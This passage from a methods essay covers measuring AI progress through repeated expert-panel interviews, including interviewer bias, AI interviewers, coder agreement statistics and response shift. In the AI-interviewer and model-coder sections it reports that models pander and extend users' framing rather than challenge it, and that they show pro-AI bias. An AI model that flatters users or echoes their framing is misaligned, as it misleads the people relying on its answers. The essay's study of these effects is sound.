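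The format of an answer can matter even more than the description. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. The report's author thought this was a particular problem with very small probabilities, and he is probably right that the answers to few questions about AI at work would shift that much.

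The safest way to report the imaginary panel's results is to stick to the question the experts answered. If 16 of 40 experts name a task, 40% of the panel said AI completed it to their standard last month. This doesn't mean that AI succeeds at the task 40% of the time, or that the chance AI can do it is 40%.

### What the interviewer adds

An interviewer effect is the part of an answer that depends on who asks or how they ask, rather than on what the respondent knows. Suppose an engineer on the panel answers the recurring question about what AI has done with "Nothing, really." One interviewer thanks her and moves on. Another asks, "What about the test scripts you mentioned earlier?" and she says AI did finish those. She is honest with both interviewers, but the test scripts are counted only when the interviewer follows up.

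Suppose each interviewer meets 12 experts who at first name no task, and three of the second interviewer's experts name one after she reminds them. If the first interviewer leaves after the first wave and his replacement also gives reminders, three more experts will name a task in the second wave, a rise of 7.5 percentage points with no change in the AI. Reminders are useful, but every expert has to get the same one, in the same words, in every wave. The wording should also leave the answer open. "Did AI do any part of the test scripts, and who finished them?" is better than "So AI did the test scripts?", which a tired person may simply agree to.

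People also like to tell a study's sponsor what it wants to hear, which varies from sponsor to sponsor. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, it approached them through internal channels and direct messages. They therefore knew that the company asking also made the product, which might have encouraged flattering answers. But the same employer's survey about the safety threshold gave staff a reason to play the model down, because a high estimate could bring stricter rules. Since the sponsor's influence can push answers in opposite directions even within one company, an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

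Companies can also have some control over what outside reviewers publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic required METR to let the company read its review before publication and gave the company a general right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR disclosed the arrangement and wants to limit such rights in future.

Interviewers who know the hypothesis can bias the results even when they mean to be fair, because they tend to follow up answers that don't fit it and accept those that do. Anthropic's benchmark trend had turned sharply upwards before Mythos Preview, which raised the question of whether AI was now speeding up its own development. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the main advances "to confirm" that they had made them without significant help from AI, and the interviewees said they had. This may well be true, and the company gave outside reviewers more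 details. But researchers like credit for their discoveries, and the interviewers were looking for confirmation, so both sides had reasons to prefer the same answer. An interviewer who did not know what was at stake could have asked which tools each person used at every stage and what each tool contributed.

### How much two interviewers cost

When one person conducts many interviews, her habits affect all of them, and the answers resemble each other more than they would otherwise. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. (This only works if chance decides who interviews whom. If one interviewer gets all the biologists, nobody can separate her habits from theirs.)

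Say that single answers have a variance of σ² and that an interviewer collects m of them. If they were independent, their sum would have a variance of mσ². But each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs also contributes ρσ², so the variance is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than in a study where no two experts share an interviewer. For the panel, with 20 interviews per interviewer and an assumed ρ of 0.05, it is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 40 interviews therefore give about as much information as 20 independent ones (40/1.95). If 40% of the panel name a task, the standard error of that figure rises from 7.7 points to 10.8.

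More interviewers would help, as the table shows for the same 40 experts and the same ρ.

| Interviewers | Interviews each | Design effect | Worth in independent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.95 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.95 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.45 | 27.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.20 | 33.3 |

With two interviewers and ρ = 0.05, adding more experts helps little. Even 1,000 interviews are worth only about 39 independent ones, and no number of experts can bring the total above 2/ρ = 40. The result is sensitive to ρ, though, and at ρ = 0.01 the original 40 interviews are worth about 34. Two interviewers are also too few to estimate ρ from the panel's own data, since they provide only one difference between interviewers.

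Trends are more reliable than levels as long as the same interviewers stay with the same experts, because each interviewer's habits then cancel between waves. Replacing an interviewer can distort the trend. For a task that 40% of the panel name, the variance of a single answer is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Interviewers account for 5% of that, or 0.012. The square root is 0.11, so a typical interviewer moves her experts' share up or down by about 11 points. Replacing her changes it by 0.11 × √2, or about 15 points, in either direction. Since this affects half the panel, the overall figure moves by about eight points.

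In the example from the first section, the rise from 16 to 22 experts was 15 points, with a standard error of 7.5. If one of the two interviewers changed between the waves, the standard error is closer to 11 points, and the rise is no longer convincing.

### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer can question the whole panel with the same instructions, which removes differences between human interviewers. Anthropic has described in detail how its Claude-based tool conducted 1,250 interviews in 2025.

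In the planning stage, researchers write a system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, with the study's aims and advice on good interviewing. The AI uses this prompt to draft the questions and their order, and the researchers edit the plan. In the second stage, the AI interviews each participant for about 10 to 15 minutes. The interviews are semi-structured, so the AI follows the plan but adapts its questions to the answers. In the third stage, a researcher works through the transcripts with the AI, which answers the study's questions and picks out quotations. A separate AI tool groups the themes and counts how many participants mentioned each.

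Using an AI interviewer standardises much of the interview. No participant gets a tired or bored interviewer, and researchers can read the exact instructions the AI was given, which they can't do with a human interviewer's habits. It also makes large samples affordable. But the follow-up questions still vary from one person to the next, and 15 minutes is not long. Checking a single failure (which model, when, how many attempts, what the output looked like) could easily take a third of that time.

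The planning stage can also introduce the problems that blind interviewers avoid. Anthropic put its hypotheses about each group into the system prompt. The stated goal for the scientists' interviews included examining their "trust levels, and barriers to adoption". Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of those interviews. The scientists surely worry about reliability, and many gave good reasons, but an interviewer instructed to ask about trust will hear about it more often than one who asks what happened last month. Similarly, all 125 people in the creative professions mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work. Because the agreement was unanimous, it is worth checking whether the interviewer raised the subject first, and anyone can do so in the transcripts Anthropic published.

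Participants were also talking about AI to an AI, on the website of the company that makes it. This may have made some of them too polite to complain and others more inclined to. The interviewer may even have reinforced the views participants already held. A chemical engineer in the same study said that, in his own work, AI "tends to pander" and changes its answer with the phrasing of the question. In its biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise found that the model extends whatever framing the user supplies and rarely challenges it. An interviewer that did this would encourage enthusiasts to be more enthusiastic and sceptics to be more sceptical, so the panel would look more divided than it is, though the average might hardly change. This is a hypothesis to test, because neither observation is about an AI conducting interviews.

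The greatest danger for a trend is that companies keep replacing the models that conduct the interviews. A newer model may be better at noticing a vague answer and asking about it, and so lead the same expert to report more completed tasks. The count would then rise because the interviewer had improved, just when the researchers expect progress in AI. If two versions of a model differ as much as two human interviewers do at ρ = 0.05, a new version typically shifts the panel's figure by about 15 points, which is as large as the rise from 16 to 22 experts.

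Researchers should keep the same version of the interviewer throughout the study. If the developer withdraws it, they should run the old and new versions side by side for one wave and measure the difference. The panel is too small to measure this difference well, so they should compare the versions on a large outside sample first. With 20 experts for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. With 1,250 people, as in Anthropic's study, it would be under three.

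The same design would show how AI and human interviewers differ if participants were randomly assigned to one or the other and asked the same questions. Anthropic used an AI interviewer for all 1,250 interviews, so its data can't show what people would have told a human.

### Keeping quiet about AI

Many people also have reasons to report less success with AI than they had. In Anthropic's interviews, 69% of the 1,000 people from the general workforce mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and 70% of the 125 in creative professions talked about managing their peers' judgement. A fact-checker said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and explained, "I don't tell anyone my process". A map artist did not want their brand tied to AI and its reputation. A salesperson had heard colleagues say they felt slighted by emails that AI had obviously written.

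These percentages don't show how many people would hide their AI use from an interviewer, because everyone counted had just told Anthropic's AI interviewer about it. They may have found it easier to confide in an AI than in a member of their own profession, or they may have held back from the AI too, since they had agreed to let Anthropic publish the transcripts. One musician hated to admit to the AI that a plugin was mostly in control. Someone that reluctant might not admit it at all to a fellow musician who sits on a prize committee.

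A change in stigma between waves can distort the trend. Suppose AI completes a certain task for 22 of the 40 experts in both waves. In the first wave, six of the 22 are too embarrassed to say so, and the interviewers count 16. Six months later, everyone in the profession admits to using AI, and the interviewers count all 22. The panel again shows a rise of 15 points, but only the experts' candour has changed. A scandal over AI-written papers could have the opposite effect by making experts more careful about what they say.

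When people may not answer a sensitive question truthfully, survey researchers can use a list experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "AI finished a piece of my work last month and I did not tell my colleagues." Nobody reveals which statements apply, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share of people for whom the fifth is true. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about one, the standard error with 20 people in each half is √(1/20 + 1/20), or 32 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With 500 in each half, it is about six points.

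A panel of 40 therefore needs simpler protections. The interviewer can come from outside the profession and promise to publish only totals. She can also ask experts in every wave whether their colleagues know how much AI they themselves use. If the share who say yes rises along with the number of completed tasks, some of the apparent progress may reflect experts becoming more open about using AI.

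## Turning transcripts into comparable data

Before anyone can report that 16 of 40 experts named a task, coders have to decide what each expert's words in the transcript count as. The method's third premise is that these decisions preserve what the experts said. A small change in how coders apply one rule can move the panel's figure by seven percentage points, about half of the rise from 16 to 22 experts.

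### Coding one answer

Suppose a software engineer on the panel answers the recurring question like this: "The test suite for the billing module, basically. The agent in my editor wrote it and ran it, and I fixed two lines. It had a go at the database migration too, but I threw that out and did it by hand. A friend in payments says it did hers in one go." When the interviewer asks, she names the model as Claude Opus 4.8 and shows the change history for the test suite, but she kept nothing from the agent's migration attempt.

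The coders first split the answer into three passages, one for each task. Splitting seems to be easier than labelling. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert divided and labelled Sumerian myths three times, five weeks to ten months apart, and three language models did the same ten times each. Their readings matched more closely on where a passage ends than on what to call it.

Next, the coders score each passage using the codebook. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-level scale for interviews with mathematics teachers: 0 if a concept was absent or misapplied, 1 if it was implicit or incomplete, and 2 if the teacher explained it clearly. The panel can use a similar scale for finished work.

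- 0: The AI did not finish the task, or the expert discarded the result.
- 1: The AI did part of the task, or its result needed more than ten minutes of correction.
- 2: The expert used the result after at most ten minutes of correction.

The engineer still judges by her own standard whether the test suite is good enough to use. The ten-minute rule only determines whether she or the AI finished it. The limit is arbitrary, but it makes two corrected lines count the same way in every wave. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend giving each category signs that a text belongs in it, signs that it doesn't, and a question for borderline cases. Their advice is for prompting language models, but human coders need the same things.

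The codebook also has to separate capability from uplift. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) draws on an August 2026 survey that asked Microsoft developers whether they could now do anything at work that they couldn't do before AI. The question was deliberately broad so that developers could decide what counted. A database specialist might answer that she can now build web pages. From that answer, a coder would know what she can do with help, but not how much of the page the AI built. The panel's coders should therefore record what the AI produced and leave the passage unscored if the expert didn't say.

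The engineer's answer then becomes three rows of data.

| Task | Model | Autonomy | Quality | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite, billing module | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 2 | Change history shown |
| Database migration | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 0 | None kept |
| Friend's database migration | Not stated | Not stated | Not scored | Second-hand |

The autonomy levels come from *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning. They run from 0, for work without AI, to 4, for research an AI does on its own. At level 1 the AI writes text or code but doesn't run it, and at level 3 an agent edits files, runs commands and builds on the results.

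Autonomy needs its own column in the coded data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a highly autonomous system can produce trivial or incorrect work, and recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability and reliability. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) likewise separates how an AI reached a mathematical result from how it was checked. If coders combined everything into one score for "how well the AI did", the engineer's score might rise just because she had started letting the agent run unattended.

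The friend's migration is not counted. Nobody can ask her about it, and if she is also on the panel, the same success would count twice.

Finally, the coders fill in a table with one row per expert and one column per wave. For the test-suite task, four rows might look like this.

| Expert | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Tried, failed | Completed | Completed |
| Engineer B | Completed | Completed | Not interviewed |
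| Biologist | Not tried | Not tried | Tried, failed |
| Mathematician | Not asked | Not tried | Completed |

Only "completed" adds to the count, but the other entries mean different things. "Tried, failed" is evidence about the AI, "not tried" is evidence about the expert, and "not asked" and "not interviewed" are gaps in the study.

### Where the codes come from

The scale above belongs to a fixed codebook, which researchers write before they start coding. They can also develop codes from the text. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) describes this process for teachers' requests to an AI platform. A language model first described samples of the requests in its own words. The researchers merged labels that meant the same thing, such as "create quiz" and "generate formative assessment". They then gave the model the resulting list, with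 the option of answering "Other" and explaining why. When the same explanation kept coming up, as it did for homeschooling, they added a code. They also merged or removed rare codes that were unclear or that the model often misapplied.

This produced 67 codes. But when three people applied them to 2,560 newer messages, they needed five more, including one for classroom management and one for school district finance. These gaps had not shown up in the earlier stages, which covered about eight times as much material. A codebook written from a panel's first wave will probably have gaps too, and the coders are likely to notice them only when they apply it to later transcripts.

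In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the researcher reads the transcripts repeatedly and develops themes as her understanding deepens, without a codebook fixed in advance. Its proponents reject statistics of agreement between coders. In their view, a researcher constructs meaning from a text using her own knowledge and perspective, so two careful readers may legitimately interpret it differently. They also argue that high agreement may only show that a team has trained its members to read the same way.

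*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this last argument. Three people and five language models applied the 72-code list to the teachers' messages, and a researcher with a doctorate in education then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. The human coders agreed fairly well with each other on which messages were about planning an entire lesson. But in disputed cases, the expert endorsed that code 56% of the time when a model had applied it and only 32% when a person had. The human coders apparently shared a habit of applying it too narrowly. This was one expert's opinion, and another might have sided with the humans.

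Still, coders have to agree before their counts can show a trend. If every careful reading is legitimate, the difference between 16 and 22 may only reflect different readings. Agreement shows that coders apply the same rule, even if it can't prove the rule is right, and a constant bias distorts a trend much less than a changing one. Researchers who want to know why an expert changed her mind about AI can still read the transcripts reflexively, as long as they don't take the counts from that reading.

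### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders each read 100 passages and decide whether AI completed a task. Both say yes to four and no to 86. They disagree about the other ten, with each coder saying yes to five of them. Their 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two coders who say no to most passages would often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

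κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Each coder says yes to nine passages and no to 91. Two people who answered at random at those rates would agree on 0.09² + 0.91² ≈ 0.836 of the passages, so

κ = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial, so these coders fall well short. A coder who said no to all 100 passages would agree with either of them 91% of the time, more often than they agree with each other, but her kappa with either would be zero.

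Kappa is unstable when a code is very rare or very common. Tang and colleagues found that, for one of their four themes, a language model matched the human scores for 93% of 60 transcripts, but kappa was only 0.20. When they ran the model ten times and took the most frequent answer, it matched the human scores for two more transcripts, raising agreement to 97% and kappa to 0.49.

They also used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided categories. For the 100 passages above, AC1 is 0.88. Since a team could truthfully report either 0.39 or 0.88, it should also publish the counts. Here, at least one coder saw a completed task in 14 passages, but both coders saw one in only four of those.

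Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also gives about 0.39 here. Unlike kappa in its basic form, it can handle more than two coders, missing answers and ordered scales, on which confusing 0 with 2 is worse than confusing 1 with 2. But *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* notes that alpha is a poor fit when one passage can have several codes, because the standard version treats a partial match as complete disagreement. The paper uses Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of codes both coders assigned by the number at least one of them assigned.

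### How coding drift creates a trend

None of these statistics reveals whether two coders are changing their habits together. Suppose AI really completed a task for 30% of the panel, or 12 of the 40 experts, in both waves. The coders recognise 80% of the true cases (their sensitivity). In the first wave they also correctly reject 95% of the others (their specificity). By the second wave they have heard so many stories of AI finishing things that they give "it mostly got there" the benefit of the doubt, and their specificity falls to 85%. The share they report is

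sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

The coders report 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 27.5% in the first wave and 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 34.5% in the second. The panel's figure rises by seven points although neither the AI nor the experts' accounts have changed. The same drift can exaggerate real progress. If the true share had risen by eight points, to 38%, the coders would have reported 39.7% in the second wave, a rise of about 12 points.

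If coders' error rates stay constant, real trends look smaller than they are, though the errors don't create a trend where none exists. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, coders detect 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 75% of any change, so a true rise of 20 percentage points appears as a rise of 15.

The simplest protection is to hide the wave from the coders. Someone else removes the dates and shuffles the transcripts from all waves together. That person also has to remove model names, because an interview that mentions Claude Opus 4.8 can't be from 2025. They can enter the model in its column and replace the name with "the AI". Coders may still guess the year from what the experts describe.

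A stronger check is to recode the old transcripts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that even the same coder would probably label some texts differently a year later. If the coders in the example recoded the first wave with their new habits, they would get 34.5% for both waves, and the false rise would disappear.

Researchers should also have two people independently code a sample from every wave. If their kappa falls, the rules have become unclear or one coder has drifted. If a senior coder then settles what the right answers were, the team can estimate sensitivity and specificity and work backwards to the true share:

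true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the second wave this gives (0.345 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.65 = 30%. But on a single task, only 28 of the 40 experts are true negatives, and an estimate of 85% from 28 people has a standard error of about seven points. The team would have to pool its decisions on many tasks to detect the change from 95% to 85%.

### Questions that nobody thought to ask

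Fixed questions and codes can miss relevant topics. In *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency*, Ribeiro, Alves and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 software developers in Brazil about what was slowing them down. They ran 12 surveys between February and June 2026 and interviewed 18 of the developers. The first survey had 49 yes-or-no questions, none of which concerned generative AI.

AI came up in the first eight interviews, which took place between weeks 2 and 5 and covered work in general and the tools people used. The researchers then made it one of two subjects for another ten interviews and added three questions about it to the survey from the tenth wave on. A fixed questionnaire would have left the subject out. In each of the last three waves, six of the 27 participants (22%) said they had not used AI on a task where it could have helped. AI also became the most frequent theme in the interviews,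 with 31 coded excerpts, partly because the researchers asked about it directly in the second round.

Three waves of answers are too few for a trend, and the study can't show whether the problem was growing or shrinking before the tenth wave. Ribeiro and colleagues compared waves only for questions whose wording had stayed the same. Their interview coding would be hard to use for a trend because they sorted 320 excerpts into 236 codes, about 1.4 excerpts per code, which is fine for finding themes but leaves almost nothing to count. They also report no figure for agreement between coders, and they did not record when the interviews took place precisely enough to match them to survey waves.

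The study also shows why a table needs a separate entry for each kind of missing data. Its chart shows 0% for any wave in which the survey didn't include a question, so a careless reader would think the AI problems rose from 0% to 22%. The researchers also calculated every percentage from all 27 developers, which effectively counted anyone who skipped a wave as a "no". Only 13 people answered in the ninth wave, so even a unanimous "yes" would have appeared as 48%. Reports of delays caused by other teams seemed to show a statistically significant decline over the study (r = −0.63, p = 0.038). When the researchers divided by the number who answered each wave instead, the decline was much weaker and no longer significant (r = −0.14, p = 0.68).

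A panel can keep its core questions fixed and still pick up new subjects. The interviewer asks the core questions first and ends with an open one, such as "Did AI do anything last month that we haven't talked about?" When several experts raise the same new subject, the researchers add a code for it and note the date. They keep the old codes unchanged and add a question about the new subject after the existing ones, so it can't influence the answers to them.

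If coders add a new code in May, they can still search February's transcripts for it. Questionnaires don't allow this, because February's respondents never answered a question written in May. The count from the February transcripts is a minimum, since some experts will have had the same experience without mentioning it. A proper trend for the new code begins only with the first wave in which interviewers asked every expert about it.

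### Language models as coders

Because hand coding is slow, many researchers now give the codebook and transcripts to a language model. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Chatta Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) compared GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with human coding of transcripts in physics education. After the researchers tuned the prompts and settings, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth.

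Tang and colleagues tested how prompt design affects a model's agreement with experts. Two experts agreed on scores for 72 interviews with mathematics teachers. The researchers used 12 of these to clarify their instructions to the model and choose better examples. GPT-4.1 then scored the other 60 under eight conditions, four with the original prompt and four with the improved one. With the original prompt, agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.43, and asking the model to reason step by step from the evidence to a score lowered it to 0.36. With the improved prompt, the same reasoning steps raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60. Still, the model matched the experts on all four themes in only 47% of the interviews. Running it ten times helped identify unstable decisions that a person should review, though a model can also be consistently wrong.

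The models tested by Liu and colleagues did badly by the usual standard. Their average Jaccard similarity with the human coders was 0.30, compared with 0.52 among the humans. But when the expert preferred one coding in a human–model pair, she chose the human one 51.5% of the time. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, GPT-4o 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. The models were weakest where a coder had to infer an intention that the teacher hadn't stated. For teaching materials adapted to different levels of ability, the expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human codings and 27% of the models'. Coding an engineer's remark such as "it got there, I suppose" requires the same kind of inference.

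A model can be accurate on average and still get a trend wrong, because its errors may depend on who is speaking. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found such errors in interviews with Rohingya refugees, although the models they tested are now very old. In a much larger test, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 social science hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Errors were most common near the threshold of statistical significance, where the rate approached 70%. The panel's rise from 16 to 22 is about twice its standard error, which is close to that threshold.

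Newer models have not removed the danger. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 on tweets by American legislators. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were less uncivil than Democrats'. All ten model set-ups gave the opposite result, which was statistically significant in eight.

Language models may be especially unreliable coders when the subject is AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10%, but actual salaries in the matched jobs differed by less than 3%. The experiment didn't involve transcripts, but a model with the same bias might be too quick to code an AI's work as complete. Researchers can test for this by replacing "the AI" with "my assistant" in a sample of passages and checking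 whether the scores change.

The standard remedy is to have people code a random sample of the transcripts and use their codes to correct the model's results. In the simplest version, researchers calculate the difference between the shares that the human and the model mark in the sample, then adjust the model's share for the whole panel by that amount. For example, if the model marks 35% of the panel, and marks four of ten sampled experts while the human coder marks three, the corrected share is 10 percentage points lower, or 25%.

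This removes the bias on average but adds uncertainty. If the person and the model disagree about 15% of experts, the correction alone has a standard error of about 11 points when it is based on a sample of ten out of 40. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a similar loss of precision in a far larger dataset. When they hand-coded a tenth of the tweets and used them to correct their best language model, the confidence interval was 20% wider than with the hand-coded tweets alone. With their worst model it was 84% wider. When they combined three models, the interval was the same width as with hand coding alone.

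### When the coding model changes

A study that runs for years will also outlast its coding model. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o found 27% of the codes that people had assigned, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 50%. A research team that used GPT-4o for its first wave and Opus for its second would have found almost twice as many of these codes in the second wave, even if every person interviewed had repeated herself word for word. The expert also judged Opus the better coder. A better coding model can therefore make the waves incomparable, much as a new AI interviewer can.

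The model may change without the researchers' knowledge. *OLAF* (2025), a proposed framework for coding data with language models, warns that providers can alter a model's behaviour without changing its name. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite OpenAI model names that contain "latest", which silently move to new versions. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) raises a separate problem, that two researchers can phrase the same instruction differently and get different labels. In demonstrations in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), choices such as the prompt wording and the model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

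Some changes of model don't matter. The team that developed the 72 codes switched models partway through and justified this by saying that the model only suggested labels, while people decided what went into the codebook. That defence is reasonable for building a codebook, but it doesn't apply to counting completed tasks, where the model's label becomes the data unless someone checks it.

Researchers can keep the coding model stable by using an open-weight model, which they can download and store. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends considering an open-weight model and logging the model version, prompt, settings and time of every request. If the team later wants a better model, it should run the new one on the transcripts from every wave and publish both sets of results. Recoding costs little and keeps the waves comparable.

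Even a stored model may misread experts more often over time, because the interviews change. In two years, experts will mention products and ways of working that were not in its training data. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses models as judges of search results, recommends repeating the comparison with human judgements as models evolve. A panel should repeat it in every wave, even if its model has not changed.

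With 40 experts, having people code everything is simpler. At an hour per transcript, one wave takes a coder about a working week. A language model can then code the same transcripts, and the team can reread the passages where its codes differ from the human ones. The team should also reread some passages where all the codes match, since people and models can make the same mistake.

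## Separating change in the AI from change in the expert's standard

Even when coders preserve exactly what an expert said, her words may change meaning between waves. The method's fourth premise is that an engineer who says in October that AI completed a task "to my standard" has the same standard in mind as she did in April. Someone who has used a new tool every day for six months may well have changed her mind about what counts as good work.

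Four things can change between two interviews with an expert, and her answer reflects their combined effect. The AI may have improved, which is what the researchers want to find out. But she may also have learned to use it better, given it different tasks, or become stricter or more lenient in judging it.

Suppose someone could measure the quality of AI's work on a certain task on a fixed scale from 0 to 100, and each of the 40 experts on the panel calls the task completed if the quality reaches 70. The work they get averages 66, with a standard deviation of 15. If quality follows a bell curve, about 40% of the experts, or 16, get work that passes. For 22 of them to get such work, the average has to rise to 72. But the count also rises to 22 if the work stays the same and the experts lower their pass mark to 64. In general,

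share reporting a completed task = Φ((average quality − pass mark) / 15),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The count depends only on the distance between the quality and the pass mark, so it can't show which of them moved. A rising standard can hide progress in the same way. If the average quality rose to 78 and the pass mark to 76, the panel would again report 22 completed tasks, whereas by the old pass mark it would have reported about 28.

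Experts' reports can also change because the experts get better at using AI or choose different tasks. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months, and those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. A panel with so little practice will probably get better results a year later even from the same model. Since capability means what AI can do when used competently, that improvement should be attributed to the experts. Some developers in a later METR trial also said that with agents they attempted different types of tasks that suited the AI's strengths.

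### Response shift

Researchers in other fields faced this problem long before it arose in AI. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces it to research on organisational change. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski distinguished three kinds of change in people's reports about themselves. In alpha change, the thing being measured changes and the measuring scale stays fixed. In beta change, the person stretches or shrinks the scale. In gamma change, the person redefines what they are measuring. According to the paper's supplement, Golembiewski later argued that researchers must rule out gamma and beta change before they can detect alpha change.

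The term "response shift" comes from a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated training meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, many participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, although they and their therapists thought the training had helped. Howard thought the participants had learned to recognise their own dogmatism, so their first ratings had been too low.

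Sprangers and Schwartz brought the idea of response shift into medicine in 1999, partly to explain why some people with life-threatening diseases report a stable quality of life. They named three sources of it, and each has a counterpart among experts who use AI.

- Recalibration is a change in the scale. Vanier and colleagues describe a patient who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers a kidney stone and rates the same back pain at 3, because he now knows what a 10 feels like. An engineer who has seen a better agent may mark down the test suite that impressed her in April.
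- Reprioritisation is a change in what matters. After a crippling car accident, friendships may count for more in someone's quality of life than physical fitness does. A biologist who once wanted complete protocols from AI may come to care more about whether she can check them.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in the thing being judged. The OECD's returning expert, who had a more general system in mind the second time, is an example.

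Frans Oort gave the idea a mathematical form in 2005. A measurement is free of response shift if

P(answer | true value, wave) = P(answer | true value).

In other words, for a given true value, the likelihood of each answer does not depend on the interview date. An expert who sees the same piece of AI work in April and in October should be equally likely to accept it both times. Oort's formula may be too broad, since a coder becoming more lenient would also count as response shift. Vanier and colleagues' definition is similarly broad. For them, response shift occurs whenever the observed change is not fully explained by change in what the researchers meant to measure, and they treat Sprangers and Schwartz's three sources as possible causes.

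Researchers disagree about whether response shift is an error. A patient who has come to value different things may really have a better life, and a doctor would want to know that. An engineer who has raised her standard is also telling the truth about her work. But to measure what AI can do, researchers have to remove the effect of her changed standard from the figures.

### Faulty memory and the effect of being interviewed

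Response shift can happen to someone with a perfect memory. Memory error is a separate problem that arises only when an interviewer asks about the past. According to one theory that Vanier and colleagues describe, people recall an old state by starting from the present and working backwards, using their beliefs about how things change. For example, people who expect a course to improve their skills may remember their earlier skills as worse than they were, even if they learned nothing. Nearly everyone believes that AI has improved, so experts who work backwards will remember last year's AI as worse than it was and report progress whether or not they saw any.

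Panel conditioning is a change in respondents, or in the quality of their answers, caused by taking part in the study. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Warren and Halpern-Manners, 2012) argues that social scientists usually assume it is absent and should worry about it more. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence of it in some questions of a large American survey whose waves were two years apart.

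An interview about AI seems especially likely to have this effect. Suppose 16 of the 40 experts name a certain task in the first wave. Four of the other 24 had never thought of giving it to an AI, but the question makes them curious enough to try, and it works. In the second wave, 20 experts name the task, a rise of ten percentage points. The new figure is closer to the truth, but the rise wrongly suggests that the AI improved, when it could have done the task all along. NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, notes in general terms that conditioning can make answers more accurate, when people have had time to think, or less accurate, when the earlier questions have changed their attitudes or behaviour.

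Researchers can look for conditioning by asking a group of new experts the same questions in the second wave. If the newcomers name the task less often than the panel does, the earlier interview may be the reason. With 20 newcomers, the difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so researchers would miss the ten-point effect in the example unless they pooled many tasks. Conditioning can also cause a response shift. An engineer who knows that someone will ask about her AI's code in October may inspect it more closely, find more faults and become stricter.

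### Seventeen painters over five years

The study of Chinese digital painters is the closest to this method in design. It began in 2021 with 17 painters aged 19 to 34, recruited on Chinese social media. Two researchers conducted every interview together. Their guide covered the painter's background, experience with generative AI, attitudes to it and expectations. Each painter received 40 yuan per interview. Thirteen of the 17 took part in all five waves.

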